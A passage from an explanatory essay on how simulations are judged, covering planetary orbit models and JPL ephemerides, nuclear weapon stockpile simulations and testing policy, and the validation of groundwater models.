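The test works as well as it does because the modellers can run the trusted version as often as they like. They cannot run the real Earth 151 times from nearly the same state to see how much its climate could have varied. Similarly, anyone comparing a simulated brain with the original would have the record of only one life.

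## Judging a simulation of planetary orbits

The solar system has only one history too, but it is much easier to simulate than a climate or a brain. Astronomers have recorded the planets' positions for centuries, and gravity explains almost all of their motion. Even so, people use very different models of it for different purposes. Working out where to point binoculars to see Saturn takes only a pocket calculator, but studying whether Mercury will survive the next five billion years takes a supercomputer.

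### One planet and the Sun

The simplest useful model contains the Sun and one planet, each a point with a mass. By Newton's law of gravity, the planet accelerates towards the Sun, relative to it, at a rate of

G(M + m) / r²,

where G is the gravitational constant, M and m are the masses of the Sun and the planet, and r is the distance between them. This equation has an exact solution. A planet that never escapes follows Kepler's ellipse,

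r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ).

Here a is half the length of the ellipse, and θ is the planet's angle from its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun. The eccentricity e is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a very elongated orbit. For the Earth, a is 149.6 million kilometres and e is 0.0167, so its distance from the Sun varies between about 147 and 152 million kilometres.

The ellipse shows where a planet can be, but not when. As *Simulations, Models, Forecasts* (2001) observes, finding a planet's place at a particular time takes detailed numbers and a lot of calculation. For a single planet the calculation is short. One solves

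E − e sin E = 2πt / P

for the angle E, where t is the time since perihelion and P is the length of the planet's year, and then works out θ from E. A computer does this in a few rounds of guessing and correcting, and it takes no longer for a date in the next century than for tomorrow.

Runestone Academy's *What Kind of Explanation is that?* points out that the proof of elliptical orbits is about the model. Real orbits are not ellipses, because the planets also pull on one another. How soon the difference matters depends on the object.

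jorbit's *Keplerian Motion vs. N-body*, a tutorial for a program that computes the orbits of small bodies, compares the ellipse with a fuller model that includes the planets, 16 large asteroids and corrections for relativity. Both models start from the same orbit on 1 January 2025 and run for five years. The tutorial measures the gap between them on the sky in arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds wide.

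| Object | Where it orbits | How soon the ellipse is wrong by an arcsecond or more |
|---|---|---|
| Daedalus | Near the Earth's orbit | Within days |
| Wikipedia | The main asteroid belt | Within a few weeks |
| Hektor | Along Jupiter's orbit | Within a few months |
| Albion | Beyond Neptune | Not for several years |

This compares two models with each other rather than with observations, so it shows only how much the ellipse leaves out. It also covers just one object of each kind. But the order makes sense, because only Albion is far from the large planets.

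An astronomer whose telescope shows half a degree of sky will still find an asteroid that is 10 arcseconds from its predicted position. But if she wants to see it pass in front of a star, an error of even one arcsecond is too large. For an asteroid one and a half times as far away as the Sun, one arcsecond is about 1,100 kilometres, so its shadow will miss her by about that distance.

An ellipse predicts a planet's position better over long periods if it is fitted to many years instead of a single date. *Planetary Orbital Elements*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives each planet an ellipse that changes slowly and steadily over 250 years. The predicted positions of the inner planets are within about 25 arcseconds of the true ones, but Saturn's can be off by about 600 arcseconds because Jupiter disturbs its orbit strongly. That is a third of the Moon's apparent width, or some 4 million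 kilometres at Saturn's distance from the Sun. An observer who pointed binoculars at the predicted position would still see Saturn, but a spacecraft sent there would miss it.

*Low-precision formulae for planetary positions* gives formulas intended to be accurate only to one arcminute (60 arcseconds). They suit hand calculators, and many uses need no greater accuracy.

### The pull of everything else

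To do better, a modeller adds up the pulls of all the bodies. Body i accelerates at

Σ G mⱼ / rᵢⱼ²,

where the sum runs over every other body j. Each pull points towards the body that causes it, so pulls in opposite directions partly cancel. The Sun, the eight planets, the Moon and Pluto make 55 pairs, and whenever one body moves, its pull on all the others changes.

These equations have no solution as simple as the ellipse. Henri Poincaré showed in the 1890s that even three bodies have no analytical solution valid for all time (Laskar 2012, *Is the Solar System stable?*). Astronomers therefore either approximate the motion with a long series of correction terms or compute it in small time steps. With a conventional method, steps of 40 days are short enough for Jupiter, but a model that includes Mercury needs half-day steps, which means more than three trillion steps to cover five billion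 years.

The number of bodies to include depends on the tolerance. Spacecraft orbiting Mars let astronomers measure the planet's distance to within about a metre, and at that accuracy the asteroids matter. JPL's DE430 table of positions includes 343 of them. Folkner, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431*, put their combined mass at 90 percent of the main belt's. There are at least 250,000 more whose masses nobody knows, according to Fienga and Minazzoli (2023), in *Testing Theories of Gravity with Planetary Ephemerides*.

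A later table, DE440, adds bodies beyond Neptune. *暦の改訂について* ("On the Revision of the Almanac"), from the National Astronomical Observatory of Japan, explains that this moved the solar system's centre of mass by about 100 kilometres relative to the Sun. The addition hardly changed the distance between the Earth and the Sun.

Modellers can also leave out part of the calculation if someone else has already done it. *A High-Precision, Differentiable Code for Solar System Ephemerides* (2025) explains that jorbit looks up the planets' positions in DE440 instead of computing them, so the simulation includes the planets' pull on the asteroids but not the asteroids' pull on the planets. For a real asteroid, the missing pull is far too small to notice. But the program can't be used to study how a passing star would affect the planets, because they would follow the same DE440 orbits with or without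 the star.

### Relativity, flattened bodies and drag

Mercury's perihelion slowly moves around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. When astronomers added up all these pulls using Newton's law, 43 arcseconds a century remained unexplained. Some of them proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Einstein explained the remainder in 1915 with general relativity, in which an ellipse turns during each orbit by an extra

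6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) radians,

where c is the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

Whether a user needs this correction depends on how precisely astronomers can measure Mercury's position. Fienga and Minazzoli compare the correction with a table from the end of the nineteenth century, when observations were accurate to about one arcsecond. Leaving it out produces an error of 1.29 arcseconds after three years, just enough to notice at that accuracy. Astronomers now know Mercury's distance to within a few metres, and relativity moves its perihelion by about 100 kilometres a year.

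The makers of modern tables still don't apply relativity everywhere. Fienga and Minazzoli report that they use the full relativistic equation for only the five most important asteroids. Newton's law is enough for the other asteroids, because their pull is so weak that the relativistic correction to it makes no measurable difference.

Relativity matters for navigation satellites mainly because it affects their clocks. A receiver finds its distance from a satellite by timing a radio signal. The satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, where weaker gravity makes their clocks gain about 45.7 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Their speed of 3.9 kilometres a second makes the clocks lose about 7.2 microseconds a day. The net gain is roughly 38 microseconds a day. Light travels about 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds, so ignoring relativity would add about that much error to every measured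 distance each day.

The resulting error in a user's position would be smaller than people often suggest. The satellite clocks would all gain time at nearly the same rate, and a receiver already has to calculate the error in its own clock, so most of the shared error would be absorbed into that calculation. A driver following a map would be affected much less than a laboratory that takes its time from the satellites.

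The Earth's equatorial bulge presents a further problem for simulating satellites close to it. The Earth's radius is about 21 kilometres larger at the equator than at the poles, and this turns the plane of the International Space Station's orbit by about 5 degrees a day. The Sun is much rounder, and its bulge turns Mercury's ellipse by only about 0.03 arcseconds a century.

The Station also flies through very thin air, which slows it at a rate of

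ρv²CA / 2m,

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, C depends on the Station's shape, A is the area facing forwards and m is the mass. Without its engines it would lose roughly 2 kilometres of height a month. The density is hard to predict, because the upper atmosphere swells when the Sun is active. A model without drag is fine for Mars, which has no air in its path, but would soon put the Station in the wrong place.

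### Whether astronomers step a model forward

In *Belief in Intelligence*, a LessWrong post, Yudkowsky contrasts predicting planets with predicting people. When a friend drives him to the airport, he can predict that they will arrive without predicting a single turn, because he knows the friend's goal. To model the solar system precisely, he writes, you have to start with all the major objects and run the model forward step by step.

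A commenter, apparently named Richard, replied that astronomers do not do this. They use observations to calculate each body's orbital elements, the numbers that describe its ellipse, and then correct for the pulls of the other bodies. He considered this more accurate than stepping, at least when the bodies disturb one another only slightly. It also gives a future position without calculating the positions in between.

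Richard's description fits about two centuries of astronomy. In the eighteenth century, Jupiter seemed to be speeding up and Saturn slowing down, and Edmond Halley's tables treated both changes as permanent trends. Pierre-Simon Laplace showed in 1785 that the changes were part of a cycle of about 900 years, which arises because five of Jupiter's orbits take almost exactly as long as two of Saturn's. According to Laskar, Laplace's formulas came within 2 arcminutes of the observations from 1582 to 1786 that he compared them with, while Halley's tables were sometimes more than 20 arcminutes out. Laplace's formulas also matched a Babylonian observation of Saturn from 228 BC to within an arcminute.

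Poincaré later showed that the terms in such a series generally shrink at first and then grow, so the full series has no finite sum. He thought astronomers could still use the series, because they stop adding terms while the terms are still shrinking. But the result was a problem for anyone who hoped to use the series to prove that the solar system is stable for ever.

But Richard was wrong about current practice. JPL's widely used tables have been computed step by step since the 1970s. Fienga and Minazzoli explain that astronomers kept developing series until the early 2000s, then stopped because observations had become too accurate for any series of manageable length. Even the slowly changing ellipses in JPL's *Planetary Orbital Elements* come from a fit to DE200, a table that JPL computed step by step.

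Yudkowsky was therefore right about the most precise models, though "must" is too strong for anyone who can tolerate an error of an arcminute. Richard's point also holds for people who use the tables, because JPL has already done the stepping. It stores each planet's path as a set of short formulas, each covering 32 days, so a user who wants to know where Mars will be next March needs to evaluate only one.

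### How a table depends on its purpose

To make a table, astronomers calibrate the planets' starting positions, speeds and masses against about 200,000 measurements from telescopes and radio dishes. Most of the measurements are now distances to spacecraft. Fienga and Minazzoli give the accuracy of the distance measurements behind three generations of tables:

| Planet | Table of 1913 | Table of 1983 | Tables of about 2020 |
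|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 450 km | 5 km | 4 m |
| Mars | 150 km | 50 m | 1.5 m |
| Saturn | 3,000 km | 600 km | 20 m |

These figures apply only to distance from the Earth in the years with observations. Folkner and colleagues estimate that the positions of the inner planets in DE430 are uncertain by a few hundred metres, mainly because a planet's direction is harder to measure than its distance. A mission planner who needs to know Mars's position across the line of sight from Earth cannot rely on the 1.5-metre figure.

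A user also has to check which point each position in the table refers to. *The IAU Resolutions on Astronomical Reference Systems* notes that JPL's positions are for the centre of mass of each planet together with its moons. For Pluto, that point lies in empty space between Pluto and its largest moon.

JPL published two tables of planetary and lunar positions, DE440 and DE441, made from the same data. The Moon has a liquid core inside a solid mantle, and friction between them gradually evens out their rotation. DE440 includes this friction and fits modern measurements of the Moon better. In *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441*, Park, Folkner and colleagues (2021) explain that they left the friction out of DE441 because it makes the computation go wrong far into the past. Calculating the effect of friction backwards in time amplifies any small error in the core's rotation.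 DE440 therefore covers only 1550 to 2650, while DE441 covers about 30,000 years.

A historian who studies a Babylonian eclipse should use DE441, even though it omits a feature of the real Moon. Someone who measures faithfulness by representational accuracy can correctly reply that DE440 is still the better copy, and that it would also be better for the historian if anyone knew exactly how the core is rotating today. But nobody knows this, and the historian has to choose between the existing tables.

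JPL also makes tables for particular missions. Park, Folkner and Jacobson (2015), in *The planetary ephemeris DE434*, describe one they prepared for the team steering the Juno spacecraft into orbit around Jupiter. Earlier mission tables gave more accurate orbits for Mercury, Mars or Saturn, but Folkner and colleagues admit that they had small faults elsewhere, especially in how the Moon wobbles.

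Physicists who use planetary data to test a rival to Einstein's theory also have to refit everything under the rival theory, including the masses and starting positions. They cannot just add the new force to an existing table and see whether the planets end up in the wrong places, because the table's makers chose those values to fit Einstein's theory. Fienga and Minazzoli cite a study of one such rival in which skipping the refit would have made the evidence against it look about ten times stronger than it was.

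### From where to how likely

Even DE441 covers a very short time compared with the age of the solar system. Laskar found in 1989 that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, using a mixture of the two methods in the LessWrong exchange. He worked out equations for how the orbits slowly change shape, with 153,824 terms in all, and then stepped them forward 500 years at a time.

An error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres after 100 million, which is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Nobody can predict where the Earth will be in its orbit beyond about 100 million years.

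We can still estimate how likely planets are to collide. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, all compatible with what astronomers know about the planets today. Each took about six months on its own processor. In about one run in a hundred, Mercury's orbit became very elongated, and in many of these Mercury then hit Venus or the Sun.

*Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) counts 16 collisions in the 2,501 runs, for a probability of 0.36 to 1.13 percent with 98 percent confidence. It also reports 42 collisions (0.4 percent) in a new set of 10,560 runs with averaged equations. *On the long-term stability of the Solar System* added passing stars, and Mercury hit Venus in 20 of its 1,920 runs. Although these studies used different models and did not count exactly the same events, each found a small but not negligible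 risk.

There is much less evidence about the Earth. In one of the 2,501 runs, Mars's orbit also became elongated and the inner solar system fell into disorder after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 variations of this case, and the Earth collided with another planet in 48 of them. They chose this case because it was dangerous, so the 24 percent collision rate is not the Earth's overall chance of a collision.

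*Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* asks whether these collisions were a computing error. Mercury was by then passing very close to the Sun, and the time steps may have been too long to track it accurately. The 2015 paper reports 1,600 other runs, with Mercury's starting distance shifted by 1.75 millimetres from one to the next, and the Earth's orbit remained stable in all of them. But if the true chance of such a disaster were 1 in 2,500, a set of 1,600 runs would miss it more than half the time. The doubt about the time steps is therefore a better reason to be cautious about the collisions than the 1,600 stable runs are.

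Relativity matters far more to the chance of a collision than to most questions about where Mercury is. An observer in 1900 could barely detect the relativistic correction after three years, but Laskar reports that under Newton's law alone the chance of a collision within five billion years rises from about 1 percent to 60 percent. Without relativity, Mercury's ellipse would turn at 5.15 arcseconds a year instead of 5.58, closer to the 4.25 of Jupiter's. When the two rates match, Jupiter's pulls build up, like well-timed pushes on a swing.

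Laskar regards this as an additional indirect confirmation of general relativity, since Mercury is still here. This evidence is weak, and far less convincing than the 43 arcseconds, because Mercury would survive 40 percent of the time even under Newton's law. If the past was about as risky as the future, Mercury's survival favours general relativity by only about two and a half to one.

Nobody will be around to check the 1 percent figure, so the main reason to trust it is that different methods agree. Laskar obtained about the same figure in 2008 from 1,000 runs of the averaged equations, before he and Gastineau ran the full ones. Researchers have also tested the equations against the planets' present motion, and the two agree to within metres.

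### Why orbits are an easy case

Laskar calls the motion of the planets one of the best modelled problems in physics. Gravity is almost the only force that matters, and physicists knew its laws before anyone built a computer. The Sun is about a thousand times as massive as Jupiter, so each planet's orbit is close to an ellipse, which modellers then correct. Friction is very slight, and modellers can ignore the mass the Sun loses, even over billions of years.

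Astronomers can also keep testing their models. Every spacecraft that reaches another planet sends back new distance measurements, which soon reveal any fault in the table used to guide it there. According to NAOJ, Japan's almanac has changed tables four times for this kind of reason, adopting DE200 for 1985, DE405 for 2003, DE430 for 2016 and DE440 for 2026. NAIF, JPL's archive of navigation data, already lists a newer table, DE442, from February 2025.

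Even orbits are difficult to simulate where these advantages are missing. Fienga and Minazzoli leave the Moon out of their review of gravity tests, partly because scientists do not understand its interior well enough. Neptune takes 165 years to orbit the Sun, and only one spacecraft has visited it. Folkner and colleagues put the uncertainty in its position at several thousand kilometres.

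## Judging a simulation of a nuclear explosion

The physicists who worked on the first nuclear weapons often could not check their calculations the way astronomers can check a computed orbit against the sky. Some of the basic methods of computer simulation came out of their attempts to deal with this problem.

### Bomb calculations and the first computer simulations

At Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, physicists needed to know how neutrons travel through nuclear material. Galison's *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* explains that experiments could not show this in enough detail and that theory led to equations nobody could solve. After the war, the physicists turned to the hydrogen bomb, which was even harder to study because no laboratory could produce the temperatures involved.

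Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann and others responded with the Monte Carlo method, named after the casino. Ulam and Nicholas Metropolis explained it in 1949 with the card game solitaire. The chance of winning a game is too complicated to calculate directly, but anyone can play many games and count the wins. If a computer plays 1,000 games and wins 130, the chance is about 13 percent, give or take roughly one percentage point. Physicists could study neutrons the same way, by following one imaginary neutron at a time and using random numbers to determine what happened to it at each step.

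The method needs a large supply of random numbers, and a computer that follows fixed rules cannot produce any. Von Neumann instead squared an eight-digit number, kept the middle eight digits, and did the same to the result. He knew the sequence would eventually start repeating, but he needed only a few thousand numbers that were "random for practical purposes", by which he meant that every digit turned up about equally often and that no number was correlated with any of the next eight. Parker would recognise this as a standard of adequacy for a purpose.

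Von Neumann also adapted one of his models to suit the machine. To compute shock waves in a gas in 1944, he replaced the gas with a row of beads joined by springs, which a calculating machine could handle. He argued that the beads were more realistic than the usual equations, which treat a gas as continuous, because a real gas is made of separate molecules. A sample of gas might contain 6 × 10²³ molecules, but he hoped that about 100 beads would be enough. The argument is ingenious, but gas molecules are not joined by springs, and a better defence would be that the beads reproduce shock waves whose behaviour is already known.

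A simulation can run properly and still lead to a wrong prediction, as an early calculation for the hydrogen bomb shows. It took more than a million punched cards and ran properly on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. In April 1946 Metropolis and Stan Frankel reported the results and were cautiously optimistic that the bomb would work as then conceived. By 1950 Ulam and his colleagues had calculated that it would not, and larger computer simulations later confirmed this. The full problem had been far beyond ENIAC, which could hold only 20 numbers in its memory. Von Neumann's estimates imply that one person would have needed 211 years to do a later version by hand.

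Galison describes these simulations as something between theory and experiment. The people who ran them borrowed the laboratory habit of repeating a run with changes to details that shouldn't matter, to see whether the result stayed the same. This can expose a faulty program, but it is much less likely to expose missing physics, because a model without that physics can give the same wrong answer every time.

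### How large is the fireball?

Some questions about a nuclear explosion need almost none of this machinery. In 1941 the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor worked out how a blast wave spreads when a great deal of energy appears suddenly at one point in the air. Its radius R after a time t is

R = (Et² / Kρ)^(1/5),

where E is the energy, ρ is the density of the air and K is a number that depends on how air responds to heating and compression. Taylor calculated that K is 0.856 if air responds as it does at ordinary temperatures.

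Most of the formula follows from the units. Energy divided by density has units of metres to the fifth power per second squared. Multiplying by the time squared removes the seconds, and the fifth root of what remains is a length. No other combination of energy, density and time gives a length, so the radius has to grow in this way if it depends only on those three quantities. This condition holds for a while, because the fireball soon contains far more air than bomb material and its pressure is still so high that the pressure of the air outside makes no difference.

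The first nuclear test, called Trinity, took place in New Mexico in July 1945. When the US government released photographs of it, marked with times and a scale, Taylor measured the fireball. In Taylor, in *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion*, R⁵/t² stays close to 6.67 × 10¹³ (in metres and seconds) while the radius grows from 20 metres to 185. With an air density of 1.25 kilograms per cubic metre, the energy is

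E = KρR⁵/t² = 0.856 × 1.25 × 6.67 × 10¹³ = 7.14 × 10¹³ joules.

Taylor assumed that a ton of TNT releases 4.25 × 10⁹ joules, which makes the explosion equivalent to 16,800 tons. The table compares four of his measurements with the formula's results for an explosion of this energy.

| Time after the explosion | Measured radius | Radius from the formula | Energy from this photograph alone |
|---|---|---|---|
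| 0.94 ms | 36.3 m | 35.8 m | 18,000 tons |
| 4.61 ms | 67.3 m | 67.7 m | 16,400 tons |
| 25 ms | 130 m | 133 m | 15,000 tons |
| 62 ms | 185 m | 191 m | 14,200 tons |

The formula's error in the radius is never more than about 3 percent, but the energies in the last column differ by a quarter because energy depends on the fifth power of the radius. Doubling the energy makes the fireball only 15 percent wider, so a poor estimate of the energy is enough to predict the radius, but calculating the energy requires a very good measurement of the radius.

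She also needs the right value of K, which she cannot get from the photographs because Taylor's formula gives the same pattern of growth whatever K is. His estimates of the energy ranged from 9,500 to 34,000 tons, depending on what he assumed about hot air. His preferred figure required air to respond to heat in the same way at all temperatures, and he knew that it does not. He suggested that radiation from the centre had roughly cancelled the error, and gave 23,700 tons as the answer if it had not.

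Taylor noted that his figure of 16,800 tons left out any energy that escaped from the fireball as radiation. *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test* (2024) compares his result with President Truman's figure of 20,000 tons and a later estimate of 22,100 by Hanson, and attributes the inexactness of the early calculations to the missing radiation. A model can therefore follow the fireball almost perfectly and still be about a quarter short on the total energy. That error would still have been acceptable for some purposes. On the day of the test, Enrico Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast passed and estimated 10,000 tons from how far they moved. His estimate was poor, but it was accurate enough to show that the test had succeeded.

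### Will an old weapon still work?

The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, and its weapons contain materials that change with age. Officials want to know whether a weapon built decades ago would still work. They cannot use Taylor's law to find out, because it takes the explosion's energy as given, and they are unsure how much energy an old weapon would release.

The outcome of a nuclear explosion depends on many interacting processes at temperatures and pressures rarely reached anywhere else. *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report to Congress, describes the shortcomings of the simulations of the time. They represented some processes crudely and left others out, perhaps including some that nobody had recognised as important. The largest computers could not run the best models in steps so fine that refining them further would barely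 change the results. The input data were imprecise, and there were few experiments to check the output against.

Full tests did not settle such questions even before 1992, according to George Miller, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller 2025), he explains that engineers almost never tested a weapon in the form and conditions in which the military would use it, and that there were never enough tests for statistics. If ten weapons of one type had all worked, the failure rate could still have been as high as 26 percent by the usual 95 percent standard. Hardly any information gets out of the middle of a nuclear explosion, so designers also learned little about why a weapon worked and inferred the details from simulations even then.

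Full tests are an especially poor way to study how nuclear weapons age. Jeanloz (2000), in *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, pointed out that tests are necessarily few and destroy the weapon. He thought that, on technical grounds alone, studying how the parts age and carefully inspecting the weapons would be a better way to monitor them.

### Past tests and experiments on parts

The laboratories compare their programs with the record of past tests. The programs contain adjustable numbers, or "knobs", that stand in for physics nobody fully understands. The National Academies counted four main knobs and said that together they were the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion. Because modellers set the knobs to make the output match a past test, the match is not evidence that the program is right.

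Miller says that in the testing era even tests of closely related designs often needed different settings. Modellers now compare one program with all the tests of a broad category of weapon, often without changing the settings much. This check is much harder to pass because it leaves far less room to hide the program's mistakes by adjusting the settings for each test. Miller concedes that no single approach can yet describe the whole test record.

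Miller also describes an error that lasted for decades. From the 1960s, when Livermore's physicists applied their simulations to tests, the explosions appeared to violate the conservation of energy. The physicists could be sure that the fault was in their understanding, but they did not find it until after testing had ended. Designers had used the simulations successfully for years with this serious error in them. Miller counts the solution among the programme's greatest successes. The details are secret, like most of the evidence he relies on, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

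New evidence comes from experiments on parts and materials. Scientists can, for example, test old high explosive directly or compare aged samples of a metal with fresh ones. The National Ignition Facility, a laser at Livermore, briefly creates some of the extreme conditions of a nuclear explosion in a very small target. In December 2022 it achieved ignition, a fusion reaction that largely sustains itself. Miller regards this as support for the laboratories' whole approach. The result does show that they can use simulation and experiment to solve a similar, very hard problem. But the physicists at the laser could fail, adjust the design and try again, which nobody can do with a complete weapon.

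Even if every part gave good results, the whole might still fail, as the team with the leaking ocean model discovered. The National Academies found in 2009 that the laboratories usually simulated the explosion in separate stages. An uncertainty in one stage carried over to the next only if a designer included it.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories combine this evidence using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. At each critical point in the explosion, some quantity has to exceed a threshold. The *margin*, M, is the best estimate of the quantity minus the best estimate of the threshold. The *uncertainty*, U, is how far off these estimates might be. The ratio M/U should be well above 1.

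Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 100 units and the best estimate is 130. The margin is 30. If the uncertainty is 10, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3, and the weapon seems safe from failure at this point.

Then someone notices that the program treats one process crudely, which adds a further uncertainty of 25. If the two errors are independent, they may partly cancel, and the usual rule is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

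U = √(10² + 25²) ≈ 26.9, so M/U ≈ 1.1.

If the errors might go together, it is safer to add them:

U = 10 + 25 = 35, so M/U ≈ 0.86.

The margin is larger than the uncertainty in the first case and smaller in the second only because the assumption about errors has changed; the weapon is the same. The errors could easily occur together if, for example, both estimates relied on the same faulty measurement of a metal. The National Academies' basic version of the method adds the uncertainty in the quantity to the uncertainty in the threshold, which is the cautious choice.

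A ratio also means little without a definition of U. If U is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.1 leaves about a 13 percent chance of falling below the threshold. If U is two standard deviations, the chance is only a little over 1 percent. GAO, which audits for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) that the laboratories began developing the method in 2001 and intended it as a common framework. In 2009, the National Academies found that the laboratories still had no agreed definition of U.

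The National Academies use another invented example to show that "90 percent" can mean two different things. In the first case, imprecise manufacturing makes one device in ten fail. In the second, the devices are practically identical, but scientists do not know some property of a material exactly, so they are 90 percent sure that all the devices work. Using two devices instead of one raises the chance of at least one success to 99 percent in the first case but leaves it at 90 percent in the second, because the devices either all work or all fail.

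The National Research Council, which reviewed the method for the National Academies, called it "sound and valuable" and wanted the laboratories to use it more. But it found that they had not identified all the critical points and that their work on uncertainty was too narrow. They mostly varied the inputs to a program and watched the output change, which cannot reveal an error in the program's physics. At Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts, a senior manager told National Academies reviewers that measuring uncertainty was still only a goal. The Academies expected the method to depend on expert judgement for the foreseeable future.

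These findings are 17 years old, and Miller describes great progress since then. But he agrees with the last point, writing that the assessments are "not a proof" and never were, even when the country was conducting nuclear tests.

### The dispute over virtual testing

In 1999 the Clinton administration asked the Senate to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The administration argued that supercomputers would make "virtual testing" possible. In the Scientific American article *A Case against Virtual Nuclear Testing*, Paine (1999) called the plan to replace tests with elaborate three-dimensional simulations seriously flawed.

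The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputers Central to Nuke Test Ban's Failure* reports that Christopher Paine, a researcher at an environmental group, thought existing engineering methods were enough to keep the old weapons reliable, and was not asking for real tests instead of simulations. He suspected that the new computers were really meant for designing new weapons. He also thought the argument was a political blunder, because the programme would take 10 to 15 years and even moderate senators would not support a treaty that depended on unfinished computers. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, from the same year, likewise proposed cutting controversial parts of the programme, warning that some of them could set off another arms race.

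The laboratory heads and the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, defended the programme before the Senate. *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis, 1999) reports that one scientist compared the programme to giving the weapons medical checkups. The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October, but the United States kept to its moratorium. Energy Department officials later declared the programme a success. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) says the deterrent was "none the weaker" after two decades.

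Paine disagreed with the laboratories partly about what the simulations were for. A simulation can be more elaborate than anyone needs to maintain an old weapon and still not be good enough to trust a new one. He seems to have been too pessimistic about what the computers would add, if Miller is right that they helped to explain old anomalies. It is hard to say whether the old weapons would have been just as reliable without the computers, because nobody ran the cheaper programme for comparison.

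Other critics make the opposite complaint. *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*, in Issues in Science and Technology, presents the view of former weapons designers and testers that the programs "have never been verified" and that the country must resume testing at once. In the terms used here, this is a complaint about validation. It is too sweeping, since the laboratories compare the programs with past tests, but nobody has compared them with a full test of a weapon in its present, aged state.

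In September 2025 the analyst Mark Schneider said the laboratories' approach was like putting an aircraft into service without a test flight. Miller replied that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time. This reply is weak, because manufacturers still carry out test flights before a new aircraft enters service. His better argument is that a nuclear test examines one modified weapon under one set of conditions and destroys it. He also thinks that a few demonstration tests would probably succeed and make the experts overconfident, and he considers overconfidence to be the main risk at the laboratories already.

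The National Academies' example helps show what a test could achieve. If one weapon in ten fails at random, experts learn almost nothing about the rest from a single success. But if all the weapons of a type share a hidden fault, a single test under the right conditions might reveal it. A mistake in a program's physics would be the second kind of problem, so critics who distrust the programs have some reason to value even one test. Miller's case therefore depends on his claim that the remaining risk is already minimal, and much of the evidence for that claim is secret.

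He is hardly a neutral judge, since he spent his career at Livermore and helped to create the programme. But in 1992 he told Congress that the country was not ready to restrict testing, so he now favours an approach he once doubted. He also recommends a new outside review with access to the secret data, as the last one took place in 1999.

### Testing policy in 2025 and 2026

Every year the directors of the three laboratories must state whether the weapons are safe, reliable and effective, and whether they need a nuclear test to be sure. Miller reports that the assessments have never found a test technically necessary. In late 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department does not test nuclear weapons, and that people disagreed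 about whether the president meant nuclear explosions or missile tests.

*Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who warned that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and use the opportunity to catch up. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, so it has the most data for checking simulations and probably the least to gain from a few more tests.

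A year after the order, in October 2026, resuming tests was still only a threat, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech in defence of the treaty. The US government accuses Russia of secret tests. It also accuses China of setting off a small explosion in June 2020, equal to about 10 tons of TNT, but the seismic records are inconclusive. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain and France have proposed talks on better ways to detect small tests. On 19 November Trump met the leaders of China and Russia to discuss nuclear risks, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) describes no major breakthrough.

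The US agency in charge of the old weapons wants to speed up the production of new plutonium cores, partly because the existing ones are ageing. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that leading scientists have found no ageing problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) makes the same case from a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, though the Union campaigns against the new production. If the assessments of the old weapons are right, the hurry is harder to justify. Someone could still want new cores as insurance, since Miller warns that the factories are too fragile to respond quickly if a fault does appear.

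| | Planetary orbits | An ageing nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Gravity explains almost everything | Scientists model some processes crudely or not at all |
| Data | About 200,000 measurements, and more every year | A fixed record of past explosions, plus new experiments on parts |
| Tests of the whole | Every spacecraft that visits a planet | None in the United States since 1992 |
| Coupling | The Sun dominates, and the other planets make small corrections | Errors in one stage can change everything after it |
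| Cost of error | A missed observation or a lost spacecraft | A deterrent that fails, or needless tests that other countries copy |

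## Testing the fit and knowing what it leaves open

Hydrologists, like weapon designers, adjust a program until it reproduces the past. They adjust groundwater models until the computed water levels match the levels in their wells, and officials may then use the models to decide where to bury nuclear waste.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that no match with observations can establish that such a model is true. Suppose someone promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A friend who finds her at home revising cannot conclude that it is raining, because she may have decided to work despite the sunshine. A true model would match the observations, but a false one might too, so inferring from a match that a model is true is the same mistake,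 which logicians call affirming the consequent.

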